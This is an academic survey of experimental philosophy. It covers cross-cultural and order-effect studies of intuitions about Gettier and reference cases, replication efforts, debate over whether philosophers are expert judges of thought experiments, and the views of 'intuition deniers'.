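Suppose that most East Asians really do think that Bob knows, and most Westerners think that he doesn't. If they mean the same thing by "know" and imagine Bob's situation in the same way, one majority is wrong. Stich (2015, *What Is Experimental Philosophy?*) notes that Ernest Sosa, a leading defender of intuitions, accepts that they can't both be right. According to Stich, philosophers can't assume that their own side is reliable without a well-supported explanation of how the others went wrong. But the two groups may instead have different concepts of knowledge. In that case neither is mistaken, and each person's verdict is still evidence about their own concept, as Goldman proposed.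 But philosophers can then no longer speak of "our" concept without saying whose it is, or why it deserves more attention than somebody else's. Weinberg and colleagues ended their paper by asking "What do you mean 'we'?", a question that Mates would have recognised.

An order effect is harder to explain by differences of concept, because people's concept of knowledge presumably doesn't change between two pages of a questionnaire. If reading about Dave first changes their verdict on Charles, and they understand the question the same way whichever case comes first, then one of the possible verdicts misrepresents even their own concept. Instability therefore threatens theories of concepts as well as theories of knowledge itself. But it doesn't show that people differ from each other, since philosophers and everybody else might waver over Charles in the same way.

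### What a tick in a box records

Experimental philosophers use "intuition" in a minimal sense. Weinberg and colleagues defined an epistemic intuition as a spontaneous judgment about, for instance, whether someone in a particular case has knowledge, for which the person making it "may be able to offer no plausible justification". Stich thinks all that philosophical intuitions have in common is that they come quickly and without conscious reasoning.

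In practice, experimenters require even less. As Sękowski points out, they rarely check that an answer was spontaneous, and some of their methods encourage people to think. Wright's question about confidence is one example. They also don't look for any special feeling. The 2008 study, for instance, asked people how certain they were and counted both hesitant and confident answers as intuitions. Sękowski starts by broadly defining an intuition in experimental philosophy as a mental state that is a reaction to a described case and shows itself in a readiness to judge that case. He adds only the condition that people interpret the description in its context, for instance by considering why the researcher wrote it.

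This is still much thinner than Bealer's intellectual seeming, whose content has to seem necessary. Weinberg and colleagues considered the objection that they had studied the wrong state. They replied that if philosophers' intuitions about simple Gettier cases are of the richer kind, then many people lack them, because over a quarter of even the Western students said that Bob really knows. Their reply is plausible but not conclusive. The naive comprehension axiom can seem true to Bealer even though he rejects it, and it can similarly seem to a student that Bob doesn't know even though the student ticks "really knows". A student who ticks "only believes" might also have worked out the answer without anything seeming necessary. The surveys are much better evidence about verdicts than about experiences of either kind.

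Ludwig raised a related objection. He defined an intuition as a judgment that comes solely from competence with concepts, and a survey answer may also have other sources, such as a guess about what the researcher wants. That is true, and it would explain away any effect of reading order, since an answer that depends on the order wouldn't count as an intuition. But Stich and Tobia reply that people are usually unaware of such influences. On Ludwig's definition, then, philosophers at their desks can't tell which of their own judgments are intuitions either, and would need careful experiments to find out.

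Sosa suggested that people who give different answers may not really disagree, because they may use the word "know" for different things or fill in the story differently. Weinberg and colleagues had tested one version of this idea. People sometimes say "I just knew that horse would win" when they mean only that they felt sure, so students might have meant this when they said that Bob "really knows". But almost nobody said that Dave knew how his coin would land. Only 2 of 61 Western students said so, and none of 8 East Asians did. This makes it unlikely that the groups differed in treating mere confidence as knowledge, but it doesn't rule out subtler differences of meaning.

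It also doesn't show that everybody imagined Bob's situation in the same way. Someone might reason that a person who has driven a Buick for years is likely to replace it with another American car. In that case Bob's long acquaintance with Jill's habits is a good reason for his belief even after the theft, and he is less lucky than Gettier's Smith. A student who ticked "really knows" for this reason might agree with philosophers about every Gettier case that excludes it. The wording of the answers could matter too. Sękowski argues that contrasting "really knows" with "only believes" suggests that knowledge is something special, so people may apply a higher standard than usual. This might explain why many students denied that Charles knows, but it would explain a difference between groups only if the groups reacted differently to the wording.

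### Asking people to think harder

The most common complaint was that survey answers are hasty. Antti Kauppinen argued in 2007 that when philosophers say what "we" would say about a case, they are predicting the answers of competent speakers who have thought carefully and attend only to what the words mean. A questionnaire can't establish that respondents meet these conditions. He recommended discussing cases with people, much as Socrates did, so that philosophers could notice and clear up misunderstandings.

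Weinberg and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that many of their students had written short explanations beside their answers, so these students had thought a little. They also argued that if East Asian students did care more about communities, more thought might well strengthen the difference. They admitted that they hadn't tested this, and said that anyone who expected reflection to remove the differences should collect data.

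In 2012 Weinberg and three colleagues repeated the experiment with Charles and measured people's "need for cognition", roughly how much they enjoy hard thinking. If haste caused the order effect, it should have been weakest among people who scored high. Instead, high scorers were the only group with a statistically significant effect, and it ran in the opposite direction from the one in 2008. This result came from only 28 people, so it is weak evidence about reflective people.

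Markus Kneer, David Colaço, Joshua Alexander and Edouard Machery tested the objection much more thoroughly in *On Second Thought* (2021). In five studies with more than 1,800 participants, they tried several ways of making people reflect on philosophical cases. They made some people wait before answering, and offered others extra money for a correct answer. They asked some to give reasons, and gave others a task meant to make them think analytically. People encouraged to reflect gave essentially the same verdicts as people who simply answered the questions.

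This is good evidence that ordinary survey answers aren't just careless first reactions that a little more thought would correct. It doesn't fully answer Kauppinen, because writing down a reason is not the same as defending it against someone who challenges it. Philip Kitcher had suggested to Weinberg and colleagues that the intuitions that matter might be those people reach after long discussion. They replied that the outcome could depend on which examples came up first, and admitted that this would be hard to test.

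Demanding more reflection also creates a problem for anyone who shares most philosophers' view of intuitions. The longer people reason about Bob, the more likely their verdict is a conclusion they have argued for, and the less we can learn from it about how his case struck them before they reasoned about it. If the verdict stays the same, their first reaction may have survived scrutiny, or they may just have found reasons for what they already thought.

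## Replications and cross-cultural studies, 2012 to 2026

The early surveys of cultural differences were small, and most questioned university students in English. From about 2012, researchers repeated them with more people, then translated the stories and used them in other countries. The reported difference between Western and Asian verdicts on Gettier cases mostly disappeared, but the difference on the Gödel and Schmidt case persisted.

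### Gettier cases

In the 2001 survey, most Western students denied that Bob knows Jill drives an American car, while most students of Asian background said that he does. In 2013 Jennifer Nagel and two colleagues reported that lay people generally deny knowledge in Gettier cases, with no difference between ethnic groups. But Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, point out that the study had only 24 East Asian, 15 Latin American and 14 Black participants. A study with groups that small can easily miss a real difference. Also in 2013, John Turri gave 27 people in India a Gettier case from the 2001 survey, one stage at a time, and 85% denied knowledge, compared with 39% of the South Asian students in 2001. Seeing the story in stages may have helped Turri's participants notice what was wrong with the evidence.

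Two studies published in 2015, one by Hamid Seyedsayamdost and one by Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, repeated the original comparison and did not find the difference. The 2001 result was therefore most likely due to chance.

All these studies were in English. Machery and colleagues translated their stories into Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese, and questioned people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is four hours late getting home from work. He rings a hospital, learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and rushes out. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife is in another hospital a few miles away because she had a heart attack as she left work. Participants had to say whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital.

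Participants answered this question in two forms. In the plain form, the choices were "knows" and "doesn't know". In the contrastive form, they were "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know". The contrastive form was meant to identify people who say that Paul knew when they mean only that he felt sure.

On the contrastive question, between 65% and 95% of participants denied knowledge, depending on the country and the story, and the countries did not differ significantly. On the plain question, most Americans, Brazilians and Japanese also denied knowledge, but only about a third of the Bengali speakers did. Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali verb *jáná* covers both knowing and something closer to believing, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the answers.

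The contrastive question might have pushed people towards denying knowledge. To check, Machery and colleagues included a case in which a man looks at a bright red table in a well-lit shop. In all four countries, people were far less likely to deny that he knows the table's colour than to deny knowledge in the Gettier cases, so the question doesn't make people deny knowledge regardless of the case.

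A bigger worry is that Machery and colleagues recruited 521 people and analysed only 245. They left out anyone who thought any character had poor grounds for their belief, since such a person is not judging a case of justified true belief. This is reasonable, but it removed many people who had understood the stories. When the researchers included these people, for a total of 409, the results were much the same.

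In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) then gave Paul's story to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and analysed the answers of 2,230. On the contrastive question, a majority at 23 of the sites, usually between 70% and 90%, denied that Paul knew. The exception was a group of Bedouins in Israel, only 19 of whom answered. The published test result implies that 13 of them said Paul knew, but Machery and colleagues advise caution about so small a group. About three quarters of the 50 Nasa people in Colombia, the only non-industrialised society in the study, denied that Paul knew.

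Answers to the plain question were much less consistent across sites. Most people in France, Italy, Iran, Lebanon and the Bedouin group said that Paul knew, while most in Britain, Portugal, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea said that he didn't. At the other 13 sites, neither answer had a statistically significant majority. One of these was Japan, where most people had denied knowledge in the earlier study.

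So whether people everywhere share the philosophers' verdict depends partly on how they are asked. The contrastive question is arguably the better measure, because it separates knowing from feeling sure. But everyone answered it after the plain question, and some may have taken it as a hint to reconsider. People who chose "thought he knew" may also have had in mind Paul's false belief that his wife is at University Hospital. Machery and colleagues conclude that the verdict is robust across cultures, while accepting that people often use "know" and its translations more loosely than philosophers do. They had warned in 2015 that even if people everywhere distinguish knowledge from justified true belief, their concepts of knowledge may differ in other ways.

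With their large sample, they could also look for differences within countries. Men and women gave the same verdicts, contrary to some earlier reports. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high for people who solved all three as for those who solved none. Yet in *On Second Thought*, getting people to reflect had not changed their verdicts. Both results could be right if people who are good at such puzzles differ in some other way, for instance by reading stories more carefully.

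Personality also made a difference, which is harder to explain. More conscientious people were less likely to deny knowledge. Machery and colleagues estimate that if 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, about 60% of the most conscientious would. The researchers see no obvious reason to trust either group's judgments more.

Agreement about Paul also doesn't guarantee agreement about other Gettier cases. In a 2015 study by Turri and two colleagues, a man named Darrel correctly identifies an animal's species, although all the other animals around it belong to a species that looks almost identical. People were about as willing to say that Darrel knows as when the story left out the look-alikes. *Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) tested this story and two others on 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge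 in ordinary cases than in Gettier cases. The difference was smallest for Darrel's story, where it was about as large as in the original study. Turri and colleagues had compared only 98 people, probably too few to detect a difference of that size.

Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman proposed in 2012 that lay people care about whether the evidence was ever any good. Suppose I leave my watch on a table, and a thief swaps it for another watch while I am out. I still believe that there is a watch on the table, and my evidence is "authentic" because I saw a real one. If I had instead seen a chocolate watch in gold foil, which the thief then swapped for a real watch, my evidence would be only "apparent". People attribute knowledge more often when the evidence is authentic. Bob's evidence was authentic, since Jill did drive a Buick for years, so a lay person might well say that Bob knows and that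 Paul does not. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, compared the two kinds of case in the United States and India. Not all of their results were consistent with the same kind of effect in both countries.

A newer study has again found one of the differences reported in 2001, which chance could easily have explained at the time. Krzysztof Sękowski and two colleagues tested 415 participants and found Indians more willing than Westerners to say that the man at the zoo knows he is looking at a zebra (listed in Stich and Machery, *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, 2021). But John Waterman and colleagues found Indians less willing than Americans or Chinese people to attribute knowledge after reading about a way in which the belief could have been false. If both results are right, a general readiness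 to attribute knowledge cannot explain them.

### Names

The 2004 study of Kripke's Gödel and Schmidt case has held up much better. It found that students in Hong Kong were less likely than Americans to share Kripke's verdict. Critics suspected that the Hong Kong students had answered differently because the questions were in English. The original team replied in 2010 with data from 185 more participants.

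Stich and Machery list eleven later entries that report differences in intuitions about reference, with 2,767 participants in total. The largest group of studies, led by Justin Sytsma, compared people in Japan and the United States. The list includes only studies that found a difference, so it doesn't show how many found none. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, avoids this problem to the extent that researchers can find the negative results. One published in 2021 by Noah van Dongen and colleagues also found a difference overall.

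In 2018 Jincai Li and colleagues reported that the difference was already present in seven-year-olds in the United States and China, which rules out university teaching as its source. The source remains unclear. Children in the two countries may learn different habits of interpreting a speaker, such as whether to take the speaker's point of view or the narrator's. If so, the two groups would be answering slightly different questions about the name. Chance is no longer a good explanation for this difference, although it is for the one in the case of Bob and the Buick.

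### Order effects and the reproducibility project

In one thought experiment, Charles's rewired brain gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. An earlier study had found that people's willingness to say he knows the temperature depended on which story they read before his. In 2023 Adrian Ziółkowski and colleagues published three attempts to replicate this result with much larger samples, and none found the effect. The original result was probably the best-known evidence that irrelevant circumstances can change people's judgments about knowledge, and philosophers should stop citing it as if it were secure. Order may still affect other judgments, such as those about moral cases, which need their own tests.

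Florian Cova and a large team tested the reliability of the field as a whole by having research groups in several countries repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the results were replicated, a much higher rate than in a similar project in psychology.

Studies that varied the content of a story replicated particularly well, while the few that compared groups of people replicated poorly. When researchers repeat an experiment that makes a side effect harmful instead of helpful, people's verdicts nearly always shift again, but reported differences between men's and women's judgments often fail to reappear. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a contributor accepted that one sample of studies settles little but thought this pattern was typical, since many other reported group differences had also failed to replicate.

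A replication can also miss a real effect. One result that Cova's team could not reproduce linked people's attitudes to love with their verdicts about names. Machery and two colleagues later found the link in a sample of 715 people and concluded that the project's sample had been too small. Sytsma and colleagues report that samples have since grown and that experimental philosophers increasingly publish their predictions before collecting data.

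### Knobe against Stich and Machery

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), Knobe argued that philosophers had focused on the wrong finding. He said they had written a great deal about what would follow if intuitions differed across cultures, but almost nothing about why they are so similar. Knobe cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants and suggested that some philosophical intuitions may have an innate basis.

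Stich and Machery accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies that report differences, and put the total number of participants at over 40 million. That total is misleading, as they partly acknowledge. Almost all of it comes from one online study of how self-driving cars should behave in accidents. The figure for that study is the number of decisions made, and each visitor could make many. Without the three largest studies, the total is about 93,000.

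The number of studies also needs careful interpretation. Stich and Machery count differences of personality, thinking style and philosophical training as well as culture, age and gender. Their list even cites a footnote in Kim and Yuan's study of 140 people, although the paper's title reports no cross-cultural differences in verdicts on Bob and the Buick. A list like this shows that many kinds of difference exist, but not how often researchers looked for one and failed to find it. Knobe's shorter list has the opposite problem, since it doesn't show how often they looked for a difference and found one.

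Their argument about replication is better. The failed replications that Knobe cited all concerned results from just two papers, the 2001 survey and a 2013 paper on gender. Both papers openly challenged how philosophers work, so people were eager to check them. Hardly anyone had tried to repeat the studies that found agreement.

In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replied that a study can find a difference and still reveal surprising agreement. For example, a team led by Cova asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to imagine that somebody disagreed with them about whether something was beautiful. The regions differed in how many people thought one side must be right and the other wrong. But this answer, which many philosophers would give, was the least popular in every region.

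Another example involves Knobe's own best-known discovery, that people are readier to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person who causes it doesn't care either way. Erin Robbins and colleagues found the reverse pattern in some cultures, where the story they used was about a High Chief. They suspected that deference to chiefs made people give him credit for the help. To test this, they gave people in Samoa and Vanuatu either the same story or one about a commoner, and people were much less likely to say that the commoner had helped intentionally. Sosa had suggested that people in different cultures might imagine Bob's situation differently. Robbins and colleagues tested an explanation of that kind, and their results supported it.

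For someone who studies the concept of intentional action, this supports Knobe. It gives less support to a philosopher who wants to use a verdict on a particular story as evidence, because the reader's assumptions about chiefs may be producing the verdict, and the philosopher may not know which assumptions affect verdicts on other stories.

### A significant difference between groups that mostly agree

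Whether a difference between two countries is statistically significant depends on how many people answered as well as on how much their answers differ. Suppose that 1,000 people in each country read Paul's story, and that 800 in the first and 750 in the second deny that he knows. If the populations were really the same, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance less than once in a hundred such studies, so the difference is significant, even though at least three quarters of the people in each country gave the same answer. With 100 people in each country and the same percentages, the gap would not be close to significant.

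Two people picked at random, one from each country, will disagree 35% of the time. Two people from the first country will disagree 32% of the time, and two from the second 37.5%. Knowing where two people come from therefore barely helps predict whether they will agree.

The gap between 80% and 75% should matter to a psychologist who wants to know whether culture affects these verdicts at all, but a philosopher who claims that people generally deny knowledge to Paul needs only a majority in each country. The five-point gap gives little support to the restrictionist challenge, the argument that variation makes verdicts poor evidence. The 20% or 25% in each country who disagree with the majority give it more support, and that disagreement would be just as large if the countries had identical results. The Gödel results of 2004 are different in kind because the majorities were on opposite sides.

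Much of Knobe's evidence concerns effects (differences in how people judge two cases) rather than verdicts (what most people say about one case). Two groups can both show an effect and still differ in their verdicts. For example, 80% of one group might call a harmful side effect intentional and 30% say so of a helpful one, while in another group the figures might be 45% and 5%. Both groups show a strong effect, but a majority call the harm intentional only in the first. A philosopher who uses the harmful case as a counterexample needs people to share the verdict, and a shared effect doesn't show that they do.

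Shared effects matter more for Knobe's question about where intuitions come from. One study found the difference between harm and help in four-year-olds, about as soon as children could understand that someone might not care about a side effect, and Knobe notes that later studies of children confirmed it. An innate basis would explain why the difference appears so early, but its early appearance doesn't prove that it is innate, because seven-year-olds in two countries disagreed about Gödel, presumably because those in one country had learned something that those in the other had not.

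### Languages and ways of life

Machery and Stich also led the Geography of Philosophy Project with the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett, as Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* mentions. The project set out to compare how people in different cultures think about knowledge, understanding and wisdom. In 2024 it published a study of wisdom with 16 groups in 12 countries on five continents. Participants rated themselves and other people on 19 characteristics, and then on how wise, knowledgeable and understanding they were. The same two broad qualities emerged across the regions, thinking things through and being aware of other people and their feelings. Participants thought the wisest people had plenty of both.

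Participants from a wider range of societies than most surveys reach agreed about what a wise person is like. But none of them had to judge whether a lucky true belief was knowledge, so the study adds little to what we know about Gettier cases.

The evidence about those cases still has large gaps. None of the 24 sites in the 2017 study was in Africa, and no participants answered in Hindi, Russian, Turkish, Tamil or Swahili. The Lebanese participants answered in English, so only the 21 Bedouins answered in Arabic. The Nasa heard the story in Spanish, so their answers may not show how they would use the words for knowing in their own language. Given what happened with *jáná*, this could matter a good deal.

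Researchers have asked about moral cases in a few more small communities, including Maya villages and a group of Nicaraguan subsistence farmers. Almost no one has studied judgments about knowledge among hunter-gatherers or people with little schooling. Translating Paul's story for them will not be enough, because following it requires knowing that hospitals keep lists of patients and that a husband can telephone to ask about his wife.

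## Whether philosophers judge cases better than other people

Most of the people in these surveys had never studied philosophy, and some philosophers think this makes the answers irrelevant. Many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving. Physicists know that it travels in a straight line, and they don't count the popular answer as evidence against Newton. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, says that philosophers often use this comparison with physics or mathematics to present the expertise defence. This is the reply that trained philosophers' verdicts deserve more trust than lay people's.

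The defence is most convincing when it explains what the training does. Beginners who hear about Thomson's surgeon may answer that he would be arrested, or that people would stop going to hospital. These are sensible points about real surgeons, but they don't address whether the operation would be wrong in the situation Thomson described. Philosophy students spend years learning to stick to the details of a case, to notice which of them matter, and to separate similar ideas, such as being sure of something and knowing it. If the training works, philosophers should misread cases less often and apply concepts more accurately, and surveys of untrained people would be weak evidence of how reliable philosophers are.

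Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich point out in *Moral intuitions: Are philosophers experts?* (2013) that the defence needs philosophers' verdicts to be both different from other people's and better. Their verdicts can differ just because they learned to give them as students. Where lay people agree with philosophers, there is no difference for the defence to explain. Most lay people do agree with them about Paul and his wife when the question separates knowing from feeling sure.

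Researchers have no list of correct answers to show whether philosophers judge cases better than other people, so they test whether irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, change philosophers' verdicts. This test can only provide evidence against philosophers' judgment, because someone whose verdicts never change may still be wrong every time.

### Order and wording in moral cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral stories. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one story, somebody can save them by flipping a switch that sends the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can save them by pushing a heavy man into its path. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table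 shows how many gave both acts the same rating.

| Group | Switch story first | Push story first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the stories hardly affects how people judge the push, but those who have just condemned it tend to judge the switch more harshly, apparently to be consistent. Philosophers did this as much as anyone. If the philosophers in the two conditions were otherwise alike, at least 19% of them (73 minus 54) would have compared the acts differently had they read the stories in the other order. The order may have made no difference to the other 81%.

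The order in which philosophers read the stories also seemed to affect the principles they accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who read the switch story first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the push story first. He suspects that philosophical skill in such cases is largely skill in finding principles to justify verdicts that have other causes.

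That suspicion now has less support. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 philosophers and 921 academics from other fields. The order of the cases again affected verdicts on them, but not whether philosophers accepted the doctrine, which 59% did when the switch story came first and 62% did otherwise. Too few participants took the test under the original conditions for a direct comparison, so the earlier result may still be right.

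Rini had objected to the 2012 study that philosophers who have taught the trolley problem for years should remember what they think of it, so perhaps those whose answers shifted had never settled on a view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore asked philosophers whether they knew the cases, had held a stable opinion about them and considered themselves experts on them. None of these detectably reduced the effect of order. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when they read the switch story first, and 56% did when they read it second. The researchers also told half of the participants to think about other versions of each story and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

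Wording had an even larger effect. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, but 79% did when the options described how many would die. For other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Either choice is defensible because each programme saves 200 people on average, but it is hard to justify letting the choice depend on which of two equivalent descriptions one reads.

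David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which could make their choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have the same effect when people read it second. But answers were more evenly divided among people who had just read a similar problem in the opposite wording.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people on five moral stories, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants judged whether Carl should make the noises. Some read that this "will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others that it would result in the fisherman's death. Across all five stories, framing affected both groups.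 The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Philosophers appeared to do better on the shark story, where only lay people showed a significant effect. Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not hold after a correction for testing several stories. Horvath and Wiegmann also argue that a few real advantages would not be enough to support the defence in its usual form, because philosophers couldn't tell without experiments which of their verdicts to trust.

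Other studies of philosophers have had mixed results. In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer found that adding irrelevant options to the push story made people more favourable to pushing. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that personality was related to judgments about free will even among experts on the subject. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in philosophers or other people and think it probably doesn't exist.

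These experiments refute the general claim that philosophical training protects moral judgments from the effects of the order and wording of cases. But they concern difficult choices, and rewording the story of Thomson's surgeon would probably not persuade many philosophers that he may cut up his patient.

### How far philosophers agree with each other

Philosophers seem to judge some cases about knowledge better than lay people do. In experiments that Horvath and Wiegmann published in 2016, about 4% of experts agreed that a little girl in one story knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 34% of lay people. The experts' answers were probably better, because a coin flip is a standard example of something one can only guess.

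Another result was more awkward for the defence. In a case that Goldman made famous in 1976, Henry is driving through the country when he sees a barn and believes it is a barn. He is right, but nearly all the other barns in the area are papier-mâché fakes that he couldn't have told from real ones. According to reference works, specialists in the theory of knowledge broadly agree that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Yet when Horvath and Wiegmann gave such specialists stories with the same structure, the specialists tended to say that the person does know.

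Lay people, like many specialists, tend to say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, even though there are fake barns nearby. *Further insights on fake barn cases and intuition variation* tested Sosa's suggestion that people fill in the details differently, and found that lay people's answers stayed much the same when the researchers supplied the details. Textbooks say that Henry doesn't know. Those who defend philosophers as expert judges of cases therefore need to say whether they trust the specialists' verdicts, which would mean the textbooks are wrong about what experts think, or the textbooks' verdict, which would mean many experts judge the case badly.

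The PhilPapers surveys ask philosophers about their views. In 2020, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,785 people took part. About 63% favoured diverting the trolley and 13% opposed it, while 22% favoured pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people and 56% opposed it. When asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy from new matter, about 40% thought that the person dies and 35% that the person survives. The others were undecided or rejected the choice.

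These figures limit how reliable philosophers can be about such cases. About 72% of those who took a side about the footbridge were against pushing, so if the question has a correct answer, at most 72% of them gave it. For the copying machine, the limit is about 53%. Philosophers also agreed no more about these cases than about some general claims. For example, 73% accepted that some knowledge does not depend on experience, and 18% rejected it. This is a problem for anyone who expects verdicts about cases to be firmer than the theories they test. But the surveys included cases that are famous partly because they divide philosophers, so the results don't show how much philosophers agree about cases in general.

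### Practice without an answer key

Weinberg and three colleagues argued in 2010 that philosophers lack the kind of feedback that produces expert judgment in other fields. Chess players who misjudge a position tend to lose the game, and firefighters soon find out if they were wrong about a burning building. Philosophers have no comparable way to find out that they were wrong about Henry. A teacher can correct a student, but the teacher learned to judge such cases in the same way. If two colleagues disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which. Years of practice might make philosophers' verdicts more confident and more alike without making them more accurate.

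The best reply is that much of a philosopher's skill doesn't depend on feedback about verdicts. A reader who forgets that Henry's barn is real can discover the mistake by rereading the story. Someone whose verdicts contradict each other can find that out by reasoning. On this view, the order and wording of cases may affect philosophers as much as anyone, but philosophers still have a better grasp of what a case says and what a verdict on it implies. An experiment with 484 philosophers and non-philosophers supported this version of the defence.

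This is plausible, but it doesn't justify ignoring lay people. If philosophers' advantage is that they understand the story, researchers can give other people much of the same advantage by writing clearly and checking that participants have understood. Careful reading also doesn't settle the hardest cases, since philosophers who disagree about the footbridge case usually agree about what happens in it. A contradiction shows that a person has made a mistake somewhere, but not which verdict to give up.

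### Who becomes a philosopher

Even if philosophers judge some cases differently, training may not be the cause. Suppose that 70 of 100 new students share their teachers' verdict on a case and 30 do not. If only half of the dissenters leave, the share who agree rises to 82% (70 of 85). If half of the remaining dissenters leave at the next stage, it reaches 90%. Agreement has risen without anyone changing their mind or learning anything, but those who remain might take it as a sign of expertise.

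Philosophers may also have been unusual from the start. They score higher than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and high scorers more often gave the standard verdict on Paul. In research published in 2026, a computer model was better at distinguishing philosophers from other people using their answers about neurodivergent traits, such as those common among autistic people, than using their verdicts on thought experiments. These findings don't show whether such people are drawn to philosophy or philosophy changes them.

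The best way to find out is to follow students over time. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel did this for three and a half years at the University of Warsaw. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* reports their view that the results fit poorly with the idea that training develops skills for judging cases. Nick Byrd's *Are #philosophy students’ intuitions about thought experiments different because of expertise?* summarises some of the findings. Philosophy students favoured the standard verdict on Gettier cases, but on other cases they differed little or unreliably from students of cognitive science. They were also slightly less confident. Students who left the study had judged the cases no differently from those who stayed.

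The last result counts against the idea that dissenters drop out, at least among these undergraduates. It doesn't rule out selection before university, or later, when people apply for doctorates and jobs. The agreement on Gettier cases is also weak evidence of skill, because these are the cases whose standard answers philosophy students are most likely to have learned in class.

Buckwalter and Stich proposed that this kind of selection helps explain why women are a minority in philosophy. They reported that men and women gave different verdicts on several well-known cases. A woman who kept disagreeing with her mostly male teachers about such cases might conclude that she was bad at philosophy and quit. But when Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated many of the comparisons, he mostly found no difference. Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias found very few differences in a further set of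 cases, and the 2017 Gettier study found none. Without reliable differences between men's and women's verdicts, the explanation fails, although individual students of either sex may still leave because they disagree with their teachers.

More evidence about philosophers' verdicts may come soon. In July, Bauer (2026) announced on the Experimental Philosophy Blog that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were looking for philosophers to take a five-minute survey about thought experiments. Participants could see afterwards how philosophers and non-philosophers had answered each question. Hannikainen and Knobe had not published their results by early December. The questions listed for a workshop in Granada in late November included whether philosophical training reshapes people's intuitions (Moral Science Lab, *The Philosophical Intuition and Conceptual Structure Workshop*). A single survey like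 Hannikainen and Knobe's can show where the two groups differ, but it would take studies like the one in Warsaw to show whether training caused the difference.

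## Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Participants in the debate about expertise assume that philosophers use their intuitions as evidence, and ask how good that evidence is. Some philosophers, whom Jennifer Nado calls "intuition deniers", reject the assumption. They can accept that people have intuitions, but they claim that philosophers who argue from a case offer something else in support, so a survey of intuitions doesn't test philosophers' evidence.

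### What the deniers claim

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson asks why philosophers came to describe their evidence as facts about their own minds. He thinks they wanted evidence that everyone in a dispute could accept. If a critic says that Smith does know about the coins, it can look unfair to cite Smith's ignorance against the critic's theory. So the philosopher claims only that it seems to us that Smith does not know, which the critic can hardly dispute.

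Williamson argues that this retreat invites scepticism, because philosophers would then have to show that how Smith seems is a guide to how he is, and a sceptic can challenge every attempt. The same retreat would damage the sciences, since a physicist's evidence would only be how the instruments seem to her. Williamson says instead that evidence consists of facts, including facts about Smith, and that people sometimes disagree about what their evidence is. This is a good reason not to treat evidence as psychological, but it doesn't show that philosophers avoid doing so, even if doing so invites scepticism.

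In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen summarises the book in which he turned whether philosophers rely on intuitions into a question about their behaviour. He says we would want careful evidence for a claim that philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, and he complains that nobody had made a careful case that they rely on intuitions.

Philosophers' use of words like "intuitively" might be evidence that they rely on intuitions. Cappelen, who called the spread of such talk a verbal virus, thinks that "intuitively" is often a hedge, or marks something people believe before they have a theory. Ashton and Mizrahi found that intuition talk correlates with the phrase "it seems that", but this doesn't refute Cappelen, since both can be hedges.

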